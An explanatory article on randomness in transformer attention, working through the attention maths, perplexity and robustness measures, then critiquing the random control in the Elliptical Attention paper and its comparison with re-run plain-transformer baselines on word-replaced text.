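# Randomness in transformer attention: what it gains in robustness and what it costs on clean data

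## Attention, damaged inputs and the places where randomness can enter

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and passes information between them through an operation called self-attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models and many image classifiers now build on it. Once trained, a transformer normally produces the same output probabilities every time it receives the same input. Some researchers have deliberately made the output vary, for instance by adding noise or dropping parts of the network at random. Some wanted better training, others wanted a network that is harder to fool, and at least one group only wanted a control experiment. Random changes destroy information, so we would expect some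 loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is much harder to predict how much accuracy they recover on damaged inputs, which depends heavily on where the randomness is added and on the type of damage.

### Self-attention, step by step

The input first becomes a list of tokens: words or pieces of words for text, small square patches for images. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers. A self-attention layer multiplies that vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Loosely, the match between one token's query and another token's key measures how relevant the second is to the first, and the value is what the second then contributes. The layer's output for token $i$ is

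$$h_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{s_{il}}}\,v_j,\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $D$ the number of coordinates in a query or key. The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The fraction in front of $v_j$ is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The division by $\sqrt{D}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors: if the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $D$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training signals nearly vanish.

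As an example, we can compute the output for "slept" in the three-token input "the cat slept", with $D=4$. The query for "slept" is $(2,0,1,1)$, and the keys are $(0,1,0,0)$ for "the", $(2,0,0,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,0,1,1)$ for "slept". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2, and dividing them by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, so the attention weights are about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 21.5, and most of it comes from "cat".

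If a junk token with key $(0,0,0,2)$ and value −40 replaces "cat", the scores become 0, 1 and 1, the weights become 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the output falls to about −2.7. The junk token distorts the output through its own value and also shifts the weights on "the" and "slept", although neither token changed, because the weights must sum to one. The next layer then computes its queries, keys and values from these corrupted outputs.

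A transformer layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer with 64 coordinates each. It joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another learned matrix. A model that predicts the next word also sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero, so the model cannot use the words it is supposed to predict.

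### What the scores on a test mean

The usual measure for a language model is perplexity. At every position in a test text the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has for the next token. An average loss of 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means a perplexity of about 7.4. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) compares this to picking uniformly among about seven tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better. Perfect prediction gives 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary has a perplexity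 equal to the vocabulary's size. A larger vocabulary by itself raises perplexity, as *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020) points out, so two perplexities are comparable only if they use the same vocabulary.

A few terrible predictions can raise perplexity sharply. Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is 4. If the last token is junk and gets a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity rises to 16, although the other three predictions are unchanged. So when the junk tokens in damaged text count among the tokens to be predicted, any sensible model's perplexity will rise, even if the model handles junk in the preceding text perfectly.

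The measures for image classifiers are simpler. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model ranks the correct label first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it ranks the correct label among the first five. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, uniform random guessing would score 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5. An image whose true label drops from first to second is wrong under top-1 but still correct under top-5, and an attacker who only needs a wrong first answer has little reason to push the true label further down.

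Clean performance is a model's score on any of these measures with unaltered test data, and robust performance is its score on the same measure with damaged data. The clean cost of a random component is how much lower the model's clean performance is with the component than without it.

### Bad luck and bad intent

Damage comes in two kinds that people often run together under the word "robustness". Contamination is random damage that is not aimed at the model: sensor noise, fog, words lost in transmission. An adversarial attack is a change that somebody chose because it makes the model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, and a family $C$ of corruptions, they compare

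$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]\qquad\text{with}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The left-hand side averages over corruptions, and the right-hand side takes the worst case over all small changes $\delta$ with size below a budget $b$.

A model's accuracy can be far higher under random alterations than under attack. Suppose an image has 1,000 possible small alterations, and exactly one makes the model answer wrongly. The model is right 99.9% of the time if the alteration is picked at random, but 0% of the time if an attacker can find the one that fools it. Conversely, a model that withstands every change of at most one brightness step per pixel may still fail in fog, which alters the picture by far more.

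In *Elliptical Attention*, Nielsen, Teo and colleagues (2024) evaluated language models with a "Word Swap Attack", which replaces a randomly chosen 2.5% of the words in a test text with the token "AAA". Despite its name, this is contamination, because the procedure doesn't use any information about the model.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For the defences discussed here, access to the weights matters most, because it lets the attacker compute gradients, the exact rates at which the model's error changes with each part of the input, and use them to change the input in ways that increase the error. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and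 can only send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST calls attackers between these two gray-box, for instance one who knows the architecture but not the weights.

In *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023) divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the probability of every class, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the winning class. An attacker who sees the probabilities can make two small changes to the input, compare the outputs and estimate the gradient from the difference.

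An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box, which makes sense as a rule for testing, but an attacker can know about the defence without having access to the weights. The main concern for a random defence is an attacker who can only send queries but knows that the model is random, and who may therefore send each query many times and average the answers.

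### Keeping more of less

Robust performance has a trap in it, and random models are unusually likely to fall in. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged data | Share kept | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 80% | 48% | 60% | 32 |
| B, with a random part | 60% | 42% | 70% | 18 |
| C, with another random part | 70% | 52% | 74% | 18 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A on both clean and damaged data, so A is the better choice, even though B loses fewer points under damage and keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and guesses keeps 100% of its accuracy under any damage.

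Hendrycks and Dietterich use two measures of robustness. The absolute measure is the error rate on corrupted images, summed over five levels of severity. The relative measure is the rise in error above the clean rate. They divide each by the corresponding figure for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. They note that a model can do better on the relative measure while doing worse on the absolute one.

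Compared with model A, model C scores 10 points lower on clean data and 4 points higher on damaged data. If a fraction $p$ of inputs is damaged, A scores $80-32p$ and C scores $70-18p$, so A is better overall when $p$ is below $10/14$, or about 71%. A defence that raises the score on damaged data can therefore still lower the overall score when most inputs are clean. If an attacker can damage every input, however, $p=1$ and C scores higher.

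Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so equal rises in perplexity can correspond to different rises in loss. If one model's perplexity goes from 30 to 60 and another's goes from 40 to 70, both rise by 30. The first has doubled, a rise of 0.69 nats in loss, while the second has grown by a factor of 1.75, a rise of 0.56 nats. The second model's loss rises less, even though it is the worse model on both texts.

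### Where the randomness goes, and when

One can follow a transformer's computation from the input upwards and insert randomness at nearly every step.

- At the input, add a little noise to each pixel, resize and pad the image by random amounts, or hide part of it.
- Among the tokens, drop some of them. Gu and colleagues drop each image patch with a fixed probability, which works because attention accepts a sequence of any length. They also try giving some patches the position code of a different patch, so that the network receives the right pieces in partly the wrong places.
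- In the attention scores, multiply the coordinates by random weights, or leave some out of the query and key altogether. In the "cat" example, leaving out the first coordinate cuts the dot product for "cat" from 4 to 0 and does nothing to the other two.
- Among the heads, switch some off.
- In the hidden states, the vectors that travel between layers, add noise or set random entries to zero.

Noise on the learned weights largely reduces to the last case. If a layer computes $wx+b$ and noise $\eta$ is added to $w$, the result is $wx+b+\eta x$, which is the ordinary output plus noise that scales with the input. Gu and colleagues call this kind of noise additive randomness. Dropping a patch or a coordinate is non-additive because it changes which function the network computes, and its effect is not well described as small noise around the usual output.

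When randomness is added matters as much as where. Dropout, the most familiar random component in deep learning, is used only during training. Vaswani and colleagues applied it at a rate of 0.1 to the output of every sub-layer, so each entry had a one in ten chance of being set to zero at each training step. Gu and colleagues instead took image models that were already trained and added randomness at inference, when the model is in use. A network treated this way has no chance to adjust to the noise, whereas one with the same noise in both phases can adjust during training and still be unpredictable to an attacker.

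How often the random numbers are drawn also matters. If they are drawn once and then kept fixed, the network is an ordinary deterministic one with unusual constants. Random weights in the attention score, for example, can be written as a diagonal matrix $M$, which makes the score $q^\top Mk/\sqrt{D}$. Since $q^\top Mk=(Mq)^\top k$, training can cancel a fixed $M$ by rescaling the matrix that produces the queries, as long as no weight is exactly zero, though it might not find that solution. Training can't cancel weights this way if they change on every pass. But the model's answer to a given input is then random too, so a fair test has to average over draws or specify how many draws make up one answer.

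### Three things called random ablation

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that removes or damages one component to find out what it contributed. The literature uses "random ablation" and similar names for at least three different procedures.

Random head ablation disables randomly chosen attention heads in a trained transformer, for example by replacing a head's part of the joined output with zeros before the final matrix multiplication. Once the heads are chosen, the remaining network can be deterministic.

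In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) gave the name "randomized ablation" to a defence that hides most of the input, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. For example, if an image has five pixels $[0,1,1,0,1]$ and a draw keeps the second, fourth and fifth, the classifier receives [NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1], where NULL means "no information" and differs from black. "Randomised masking" is a less confusing name, because the defence removes pixels from the image and leaves the network intact.

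The Random Ablation model in the paper by Nielsen and colleagues is a control transformer whose attention scores use random coordinate weights where the paper's own method uses estimated ones. It does not remove attention heads or hide pixels.

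## Random weights in the attention score: the control experiment in the Elliptical Attention paper

Nielsen and colleagues had a theory about which coordinates of a query and a key should count most, and a way to estimate this with little compute. To check that the estimates mattered, they trained another transformer as a control, with random numbers in place of the estimates. On damaged text, the control did better than every other model they tested, including their own method, but on clean text it did worse than all of them. On images, the control gained very little, and some of the published image scores contradict each other.

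### What the weights are for

Ordinary attention treats all $D$ coordinates of a query and key alike. Elliptical Attention gives coordinate $c$ a weight $m_c$ and computes the score as

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i^\top M k_j}{\sqrt{D}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{c=1}^{D}m_c\,q_{ic}\,k_{jc},\qquad M=\mathrm{diag}(m_1,\dots,m_D).$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary attention again.

The motivation comes from statistics. Suppose each value is a noisy observation of an unknown function $f$ at its key, so that $v=f(k)+\epsilon$. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard method, estimates $f$ at a new point by averaging the observed values, with more weight on those whose keys are closer to that point. If the weights are bell-shaped and all keys have the same length, this average is exactly the softmax formula of ordinary attention, with the query as the new point. The estimator measures closeness by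 ordinary distance, so its neighbourhood around the query is a sphere.

A sphere is wasteful if $f$ barely changes along some coordinate. Keys far away along that coordinate still carry good information about $f$ at the query, and including them averages out more of the noise. Nielsen and colleagues therefore replace the distance with

$$d(q,k)=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{D}m_c\,(q_c-k_c)^2},$$

where $m_c$ is small if $f$ is flat along coordinate $c$ and large if $f$ is steep. The neighbourhood becomes an ellipsoid, stretched in the flat directions, hence the name of the method.

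Nobody knows $f$, so its steepness has to come from something the network already computes. Nielsen and colleagues use the change in the values from one layer to the next:

$$m_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\left|v^{(\ell)}_{jc}-v^{(\ell-1)}_{jc}\right|}{\delta}.$$

Elliptical Attention assumes that the keys shift by roughly the same small amount $\delta$ between layers, so if the values move a lot in one coordinate, $f$ must be steep there. The proof that this ranks the coordinates correctly requires some strong assumptions, including that each coordinate of $f$ depends only on the same coordinate of the key. The method then divides all the weights by the largest, so every weight is between 0 and 1 and at least one equals 1. This also cancels $\delta$, which the paper sets to 1. The method adds no learned parameters, and it starts at the second layer because the first has no previous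 values to compare with.

In the earlier example, "the cat slept", the query for "slept" was $(2,0,1,1)$, and the keys were $(0,1,0,0)$ for "the", $(2,0,0,0)$ for "cat" and $(0,0,1,1)$ for "slept". Suppose the values change between layers by an average of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4 in the four coordinates. Dividing by the largest, 0.8, gives weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The dot product for "cat" falls from 4 to 1, and the one for "slept" from 2 to 1.5. The attention on "the", "cat" and "slept" changes from 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.21, 0.35 and 0.44. "Cat" no longer gets the most attention because its match with the query came entirely from the first coordinate, where the values changed least.

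### The random control

In the Random Ablation model, Nielsen and colleagues draw each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and then divide all the weights by the largest, as in their own method. In the example, draws of 0.32, 0.08, 0.72 and 0.80 become weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 and 1, and "cat" gets 38% of the attention. Draws of 0.90, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.45 become 1, 0.33, 0.2 and 0.5, and "cat" gets 75%.

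Dividing by the largest draw makes one weight exactly 1 and leaves the other $D-1$ uniform between 0 and 1, so the average weight is $(D+1)/(2D)$, or 0.53 for a head with 16 coordinates. Random weights therefore roughly halve the attention scores, unless the model learns longer queries and keys to compensate. Which coordinates lose their influence is random.

The control is a good test of the estimator because it uses the same formula and the same range of weights, and lacks only the information about which coordinates matter. If Elliptical Attention works because of that information, the random version should do worse.

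### Results on text

The text experiment used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million training tokens and a test set of 246,000. The models are small, with 44 million parameters and 16 layers, each with eight heads of 16 coordinates. Roughly 34 million of those parameters are in a table that stores 128 numbers for each of the vocabulary's 268,000 or so words, while the attention matrices of all 16 layers together hold about one million.

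Nielsen and colleagues trained every model on clean text, for 125 epochs (passes through the training data) according to the main text and 120 according to the appendix. They corrupted only the test set, replacing 2.5% of its words with "AAA". Two of the comparison models, SPKDE and MoM, use estimates from robust statistics that limit the influence of outliers. MoM (median of means) splits the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages, so one bad group has little effect on the result. Performer, MGK and FourierFormer change the attention formula for other reasons. "Elliptical, mean-scaled" divides the weights by their average instead of their maximum, and "Elliptical, consistent" uses a slower estimator with better mathematical guarantees.

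The perplexities below are the published ones. The last two columns follow from them.

| Model | Clean | Contaminated | Ratio | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 34.29 | 74.56 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Performer | 33.49 | 73.48 | 2.19 | 0.79 |
| MGK | 33.21 | 71.03 | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| FourierFormer | 32.85 | 68.33 | 2.08 | 0.73 |
| SPKDE | 32.18 | 54.97 | 1.71 | 0.54 |
| MoM | 34.68 | 52.14 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
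| Elliptical | 32.00 | 52.59 | 1.64 | 0.50 |
| Elliptical, mean-scaled | 31.94 | 52.78 | 1.65 | 0.50 |
| Elliptical, consistent | 32.95 | 54.67 | 1.66 | 0.51 |
| Random Ablation | 37.84 | 46.82 | 1.24 | 0.21 |

The random control has the lowest perplexity on contaminated data, 37% below the plain transformer, 11% below Elliptical and 10% below MoM. This lead is in absolute perplexity, so the control's robustness is more than a small increase from a poor clean score. Nielsen and colleagues report averages over five runs with different random seeds. They give no spread for the perplexities, but a gap of almost 28 points to the plain transformer is hard to attribute to lucky seeds.

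On clean text, the control has a perplexity of 37.84, which is 10.4% higher than the plain transformer's 34.29. Nielsen and colleagues describe the control as "almost 10% worse", which slightly understates the gap. They may have divided the difference by the control's perplexity, which gives 9.4%. The control's clean perplexity is 18% higher than Elliptical's.

Whether random weights are worth using depends on how often the text is damaged. Suppose some documents have 2.5% of their words replaced and the rest are clean. The random control has a lower average loss than the plain transformer once about 17% of documents are damaged. The threshold is about 45% for beating MoM and 59% for beating Elliptical, so among these models random weights make sense only if most documents are damaged.

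Nielsen and colleagues call the control's performance on contaminated text amazing. They explain it with the intuition that "training a model with randomness injected into the attention matrix" probably makes it somewhat more robust, but they did no further experiment to test this. The comparison in the main text excludes the control, and Elliptical ranks second there on contaminated text, behind MoM. With the control included, Elliptical would rank third.

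The result supports half of the case for Elliptical Attention. On clean text, estimated weights give a clearly better perplexity than random ones, 32.00 against 37.84, so the estimates do carry useful information. But on contaminated text, random weights did better. The slower estimator tracks the steepness of $f$ more faithfully in theory, yet its perplexity on contaminated text is 54.67, slightly worse than the faster estimator's and much worse than with random weights. Better knowledge of which coordinates matter therefore doesn't seem to be what protects these models from "AAA". The paper's own error bound is consistent with this, because it tightens whenever the weights shrink, regardless of how they were chosen.

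The gap on clean data between Elliptical and the control may also be slightly inflated. The published pseudocode computes $M$ from an average over every position in the sequence. If the language model does the same, the weights depend slightly on words the model has yet to predict, and it could learn to exploit that, whereas random weights contain no information about those words. However, the pseudocode is generic, and the code for text may average only over earlier words. The 10.4% figure is unaffected either way because it compares the control with the plain transformer.

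It is less clear exactly what the control is robust to. Some of the rise in perplexity is unavoidable if the "AAA" tokens count among the words to be predicted, which Nielsen and colleagues don't specify. A model that gives "AAA" the same probability as every other entry in its vocabulary has a loss of $\ln 268{,}000\approx 12.5$ nats on each one, while the control averages 3.6 nats on a clean word. With "AAA" at 2.5% of positions, the difference adds about 0.22 nats to the average loss, which is close to the control's whole rise of 0.21 nats. So the control may have predicted the ordinary words around "AAA" almost as well as before, or it may have given "AAA" a higher probability and lost some accuracy elsewhere.

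The plain transformer's rise is 0.78 nats, more than three times as much. Each "AAA" may have worsened its predictions for the words that followed. The model may also have given "AAA" itself very low probabilities, though these would have to be around one in $10^{15}$ to account for the entire rise. In that case, a less confident model would score better just by giving unlikely words higher probabilities. Total perplexity can't separate the two effects, and only a reduction in the first would make a model more useful to someone reading damaged text.

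### Results on images

For images, Nielsen and colleagues used the smallest version of DeiT, a standard image transformer, with 5.7 million parameters and three heads of 64 coordinates in each of its 12 layers. They trained it for 300 epochs on clean ImageNet photographs and tested it with Auto Attack, a suite of four attacks. APGD-CE and APGD-T follow the model's gradients towards a wrong answer. FAB-T uses gradients to look for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class. Square is a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. No attack may alter a pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. In sequential mode, the attacks run one after another, and an image counts as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

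| Test | Top-1: plain DeiT | Top-1: Elliptical | Top-1: Random Ablation | Top-5: plain DeiT | Top-5: Elliptical | Top-5: Random Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.23 | 72.36 | 71.44 | 91.13 | 91.33 | 91.29 |
| APGD-CE | 27.75 | 31.27 | 27.85 | 66.48 | 68.28 | 61.74 |
| APGD-T | 27.74 | 29.69 | 28.60 | 73.37 | 74.39 | 68.72 |
| FAB-T | 71.61 | 71.74 | 68.54 | 90.54 | 90.81 | 89.43 |
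| Square | 43.55 | 47.25 | 47.24 | 80.96 | 81.65 | 78.87 |
| Sequential | 26.08 | 27.45 | 26.33 | 64.18 | 67.77 | 60.85 |

On clean data, the control's top-1 accuracy is only 0.79 points lower, and its top-5 accuracy is marginally higher. The model's larger heads may be one reason the drop is so small. A score that sums 64 randomly weighted terms varies less, relative to its size, than one that sums 16, so random weights should disturb this model less than the text model.

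The benefit is small too. Under the sequential attack, the control's top-1 accuracy is 0.25 points higher than plain DeiT's. That is about 125 of the 50,000 test images, a difference that could arise by chance between two equally accurate models. The control's top-5 accuracy is 3.33 points lower, so the correct label is more often missing from its first five guesses. FAB-T also lowers the control's accuracy by 2.9 points, while barely affecting plain DeiT.

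Square is the exception, with the control beating plain DeiT by 3.69 points. Noisy outputs should hinder an attack that compares outputs, but this score is weak evidence for noise as a defence because Elliptical does just as well with no randomness in its weights (47.25%, compared with 47.24% for the control). Whatever helps Elliptical against Square might also help the control.

Nielsen and colleagues describe these results in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the text, they say the control has slightly higher top-1 accuracy than DeiT and substantially lower top-5 accuracy. That is true for the attacked images, but the pattern is reversed for the clean ones. They also call the control's performance under attack reasonable and unsurprising, since the model is "essentially employing random defence". Yet the caption of the same table says that the control "fails to fit the clean data well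 and is highly prone to adversarial attack". A loss of 0.79 points on clean data is too small to call a failure to fit. All three models are highly prone to attack, and on top-1 accuracy the control is no more so than plain DeiT.

The "AAA" test contaminated the text, so its closest image counterpart is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as blur and pixelation. The score is Hendrycks and Dietterich's absolute measure, averaged over the corruptions, and lower is better. Plain DeiT scores 72.21, Elliptical 73.59 and the random control 74.02. On a further set of corruptions, the control scores 65.90 against DeiT's 63.68. Random weights made the image model slightly worse under corruption, whereas they cut the text model's perplexity on contaminated text by more than a third.

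The difference has several possible explanations. The "AAA" tokens are a few isolated pieces of junk in an otherwise intact sequence, and attention can in principle ignore them. Fog or blur affects every patch of the image, so attention has no clean patches to rely on. The models also differ in size and in the number of coordinates per head. The ImageNet-C scores do, however, rule out a general claim that random attention weights protect a transformer against contamination.

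The random control was also tested on two sets of unusual images. It scores 30.87% top-1 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and 5.85% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong. We need plain DeiT's score to judge these results, but Nielsen and colleagues have published three different ones.

| Where the DeiT scores appear | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Random control's lead over DeiT (R / A) |
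|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with Elliptical, June 2024 version | 5.77 | 0.73 | +25.10 / +5.12 |
| Comparison with the control, both versions | 25.38 | 3.65 | +5.49 / +2.20 |
| Comparison with Elliptical, October 2024 version | 32.22 | 7.33 | −1.35 / −1.48 |

The control scores well above DeiT in the only table that shows them side by side, but it scores below DeiT on both collections when compared with the DeiT figures elsewhere in the October version. Those figures are presumably a correction, since Nielsen and colleagues had the implausible 5.77 and 0.73 in the same place in June, but they left the comparison with the control unchanged. Elliptical's scores are also inconsistent. In the comparison with DeiT it gets 32.66 and 7.63, which are the scores of the mean-scaled variant in the other table. The usual version scores 31.37 and 6.76 there, below the October figures for DeiT. Until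 someone reruns these tests, they are not evidence for or against random weights.

### Whether the weights changed on every pass

How to interpret all of these scores depends on when Nielsen and colleagues drew the random weights $M$. If they drew $M$ once and kept it, the text result reflects unequal weights on the coordinates rather than randomness. If they drew a new $M$ on every pass, the model was random during both training and inference. They may also have combined the two, for instance by drawing new weights during training and fixing them at test time.

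Nielsen and colleagues posted the paper in June 2024 and revised it at the end of October. Both versions define the control in the same words, and neither specifies how often the weights change or whether each head and layer has its own. Both points remain open until someone checks for the control in the public code repository that the paper links to.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that the control draws new random weights on every pass. Elliptical Attention recomputes $M$ from the values for each input, and the easiest way to build the control is to replace that calculation with a call to a random number generator, which would return new numbers each time. The phrase "random defence" also fits a model whose output varies. Finally, training can in principle cancel a fixed $M$, so a fixed $M$ should cause little loss on clean text, whereas the control lost 10.4%. That last argument is only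 suggestive, because to cancel a weight of 0.01, the query coordinate has to grow a hundredfold, and training may never make it grow that much.

If the weights did change on every pass, the harm to performance on clean data depends on how many passes are used for each answer. Someone could run the model several times and average the predicted probabilities for the next word. The loss of this average is never higher than the average loss of the single runs, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Unless the published figures already include such averaging, it could recover part of the 10.4%, but it would take several times the computation.

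The attack results also depend on whether $M$ is fixed or redrawn on every pass, which the paper doesn't specify. Auto Attack has a separate mode for random models, which averages gradients over several draws. Nielsen and colleagues mention only the "default sequential mode" and report the same four attacks for the control as for the deterministic models. This suggests that they used the standard settings throughout, but they don't state it for the control. Those settings would be right for a fixed $M$, but if $M$ is redrawn, each step of a gradient attack would target a different network, and an adaptive attack that averages over the draws could well do more damage. The control's top-1 lead over plain DeiT in the sequential test is only a quarter of a point, so even a slightly stronger attack would erase it.

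## Re-running the word-replacement test with ordinary attention

The random control's lead on contaminated text looks so large because the plain transformer's perplexity there was 74.56, a figure that predates the Elliptical Attention paper. Another group trained the same kind of plain transformer, replaced 2.5% of the test words with "AAA", and got a perplexity of 46.38, slightly better than the random control's 46.82. If that is the right baseline, random weights gave no protection at that replacement rate and still made clean perplexity about 11% worse.

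### Where 74.56 came from

The clean result is the oldest part of the baseline. It comes from *Transformer with Fourier Integral Attentions* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2022), which introduced FourierFormer and compared it with a small plain transformer on WikiText-103. The plain model had a clean test perplexity of 34.29, averaged over five training runs.

They scored it by sliding a 256-token window along the test text, a method the later papers kept. Every prediction in the first window counts, and after that only the prediction at each window's last position does. Almost every scored word therefore has a full window of context, and an "AAA" stays in the context for roughly 255 more predictions.

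The Word Swap test comes from Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, which also introduced the SPKDE and MoM transformers. They report the same 34.29 for the plain transformer on clean text and 74.56 after replacing words with "AAA", but don't give the share of words they replaced.

Han and colleagues also leave unclear how they chose the words to replace. They call the replacements random, but say they adapted TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, and used its greedy search. A greedy search normally tries several changes and keeps the most damaging one. If theirs worked that way, 74.56 is a result under adversarial attack, whereas replacing 2.5% of words at random is contamination. They also kept the search from changing stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Replacing mostly names,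 nouns and verbs removes more information per word than replacing words at random.

The perplexity of 74.56 also doesn't match the average loss of 4.53 that Han and colleagues print next to it. A loss of 4.53 corresponds to a perplexity of 92.8, and a perplexity of 74.56 corresponds to a loss of 4.31. Averaging over several runs can't explain the mismatch, because the logarithm of an average perplexity is never lower than the average loss, and here it is lower. The other three models without a robust method have the same problem on damaged text, while the clean figures agree to within about 0.01. At least one of the two numbers printed for the plain transformer is therefore probably wrong.

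Nielsen and colleagues list six models that Han and colleagues had already tested, and all twelve test perplexities, clean and contaminated, match to the second decimal. Retraining would not reproduce them so exactly, so Nielsen and colleagues almost certainly copied the numbers. They describe a 2.5% replacement rate and averages over five runs as if both applied to every model, but that description is reliable only for the models they added, the Elliptical variants and the random control. The gap of almost 28 points between the control and the plain transformer therefore comes from comparing results across two papers, and Han and colleagues don't specify how much of the text they contaminated.

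### A plain transformer at a known rate

In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) propose an attention formula that rescales every key to length 1, so that a token can't attract attention merely by having a long key. To test it on text, they used the code and training settings from the Elliptical Attention repository, trained on clean WikiText-103 for 120 epochs, and scored the last position of a sliding window. They then replaced random words with "AAA" at three rates. Their comparison includes plain transformers, so it also re-runs the old baseline.

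These are the plain baselines in the four papers. "Medium" models have about 90 million parameters, and Transformer-XL can also use text from before the current window.

| Source | Plain model | Words replaced | Clean perplexity | Contaminated perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Small | none | 34.29 | – |
| Han and colleagues | Small | not stated | 34.29 | 74.56 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Small | 2.5% | 34.29 | 74.56 |
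| Govindarajan and colleagues | Small | 1.5% | 34.08 | 41.57 |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | Small | 2.5% | 34.08 | 46.38 |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | Small | 5% | 34.08 | 60.94 |
| Han and colleagues | Medium | not stated | 29.60 | 68.12 |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | Medium | 2.5% | 28.85 | 40.87 |
| Govindarajan and colleagues | Transformer-XL, 151M | 2.5% | 23.59 | 33.39 |

The clean perplexities of the small models differ by only 0.6%, so the re-run produced much the same model as before. With 2.5% of words replaced, however, the re-run perplexity is 38% lower than the original 74.56, and it is still well below 74.56 with 5% replaced. Luck in the choice of words is unlikely to explain the gap, since 2.5% of the test set is about 6,000 words.

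The random control's perplexity is 3.76 higher than the new plain-transformer baseline's on clean text and 0.44 higher on contaminated text. The second difference is too small to interpret because Govindarajan and colleagues don't give the variation between training runs for these models. Random weights did better than the old baseline once about 17% of documents were damaged, but they don't beat the new one at any share of damaged documents, as long as the damage is 2.5% of words. The published scores for Elliptical Attention, MoM and SPKDE on contaminated text are also worse than 46.38.

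In the re-run, the choice of attention formula hardly matters. With 2.5% of words replaced, the small model scores 46.30 with QUEST and 46.38 with ordinary attention. With 5% replaced, QUEST is marginally worse. In the medium model, four formulas score between 40.5 and 40.9. Using a larger model helps far more, and also helps on clean text.

However, Govindarajan and colleagues did not test random weights, and they did not run Elliptical Attention, MoM or SPKDE on text. The comparison with the control still uses results from two research groups, which may have replaced words slightly differently even though they started from the same code.

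### The loss from each replaced word

Perplexities at different replacement rates are hard to compare directly. Dividing the rise in average loss by the share $r$ of words replaced gives the total rise per replaced word:

$$\Delta=\frac{\ln(\text{contaminated perplexity})-\ln(\text{clean perplexity})}{r}.$$

For the small plain transformer in the re-run, the loss rises from 3.529 to 3.837 nats when 2.5% of words are replaced with "AAA". Dividing the rise of 0.308 by 0.025 gives 12.3 nats per replaced word. None of the papers reports this quantity, so the values below are calculated from their perplexities.

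| Model | Words replaced | Rise per replaced word (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, re-run | 1.5% | 13.2 |
| Plain, re-run | 2.5% | 12.3 |
| Plain, re-run | 5% | 11.6 |
| Plain medium, re-run | 2.5% | 13.9 |
| Transformer-XL, re-run | 2.5% | 13.9 |
| Plain, original figure | 2.5% assumed | 31.1 |
| SPKDE, original figure | 2.5% assumed | 21.4 |
| MoM, original figure | 2.5% assumed | 16.3 |
| Elliptical | 2.5% | 19.9 |
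| Random control | 2.5% | 8.5 |

In the re-run, each "AAA" adds a roughly fixed amount to the total loss. The amount falls a little as the replacement rate goes up, perhaps because the model assigns "AAA" a higher probability after it has appeared several times. At a 5% rate, a 256-token window contains about 13 of them.

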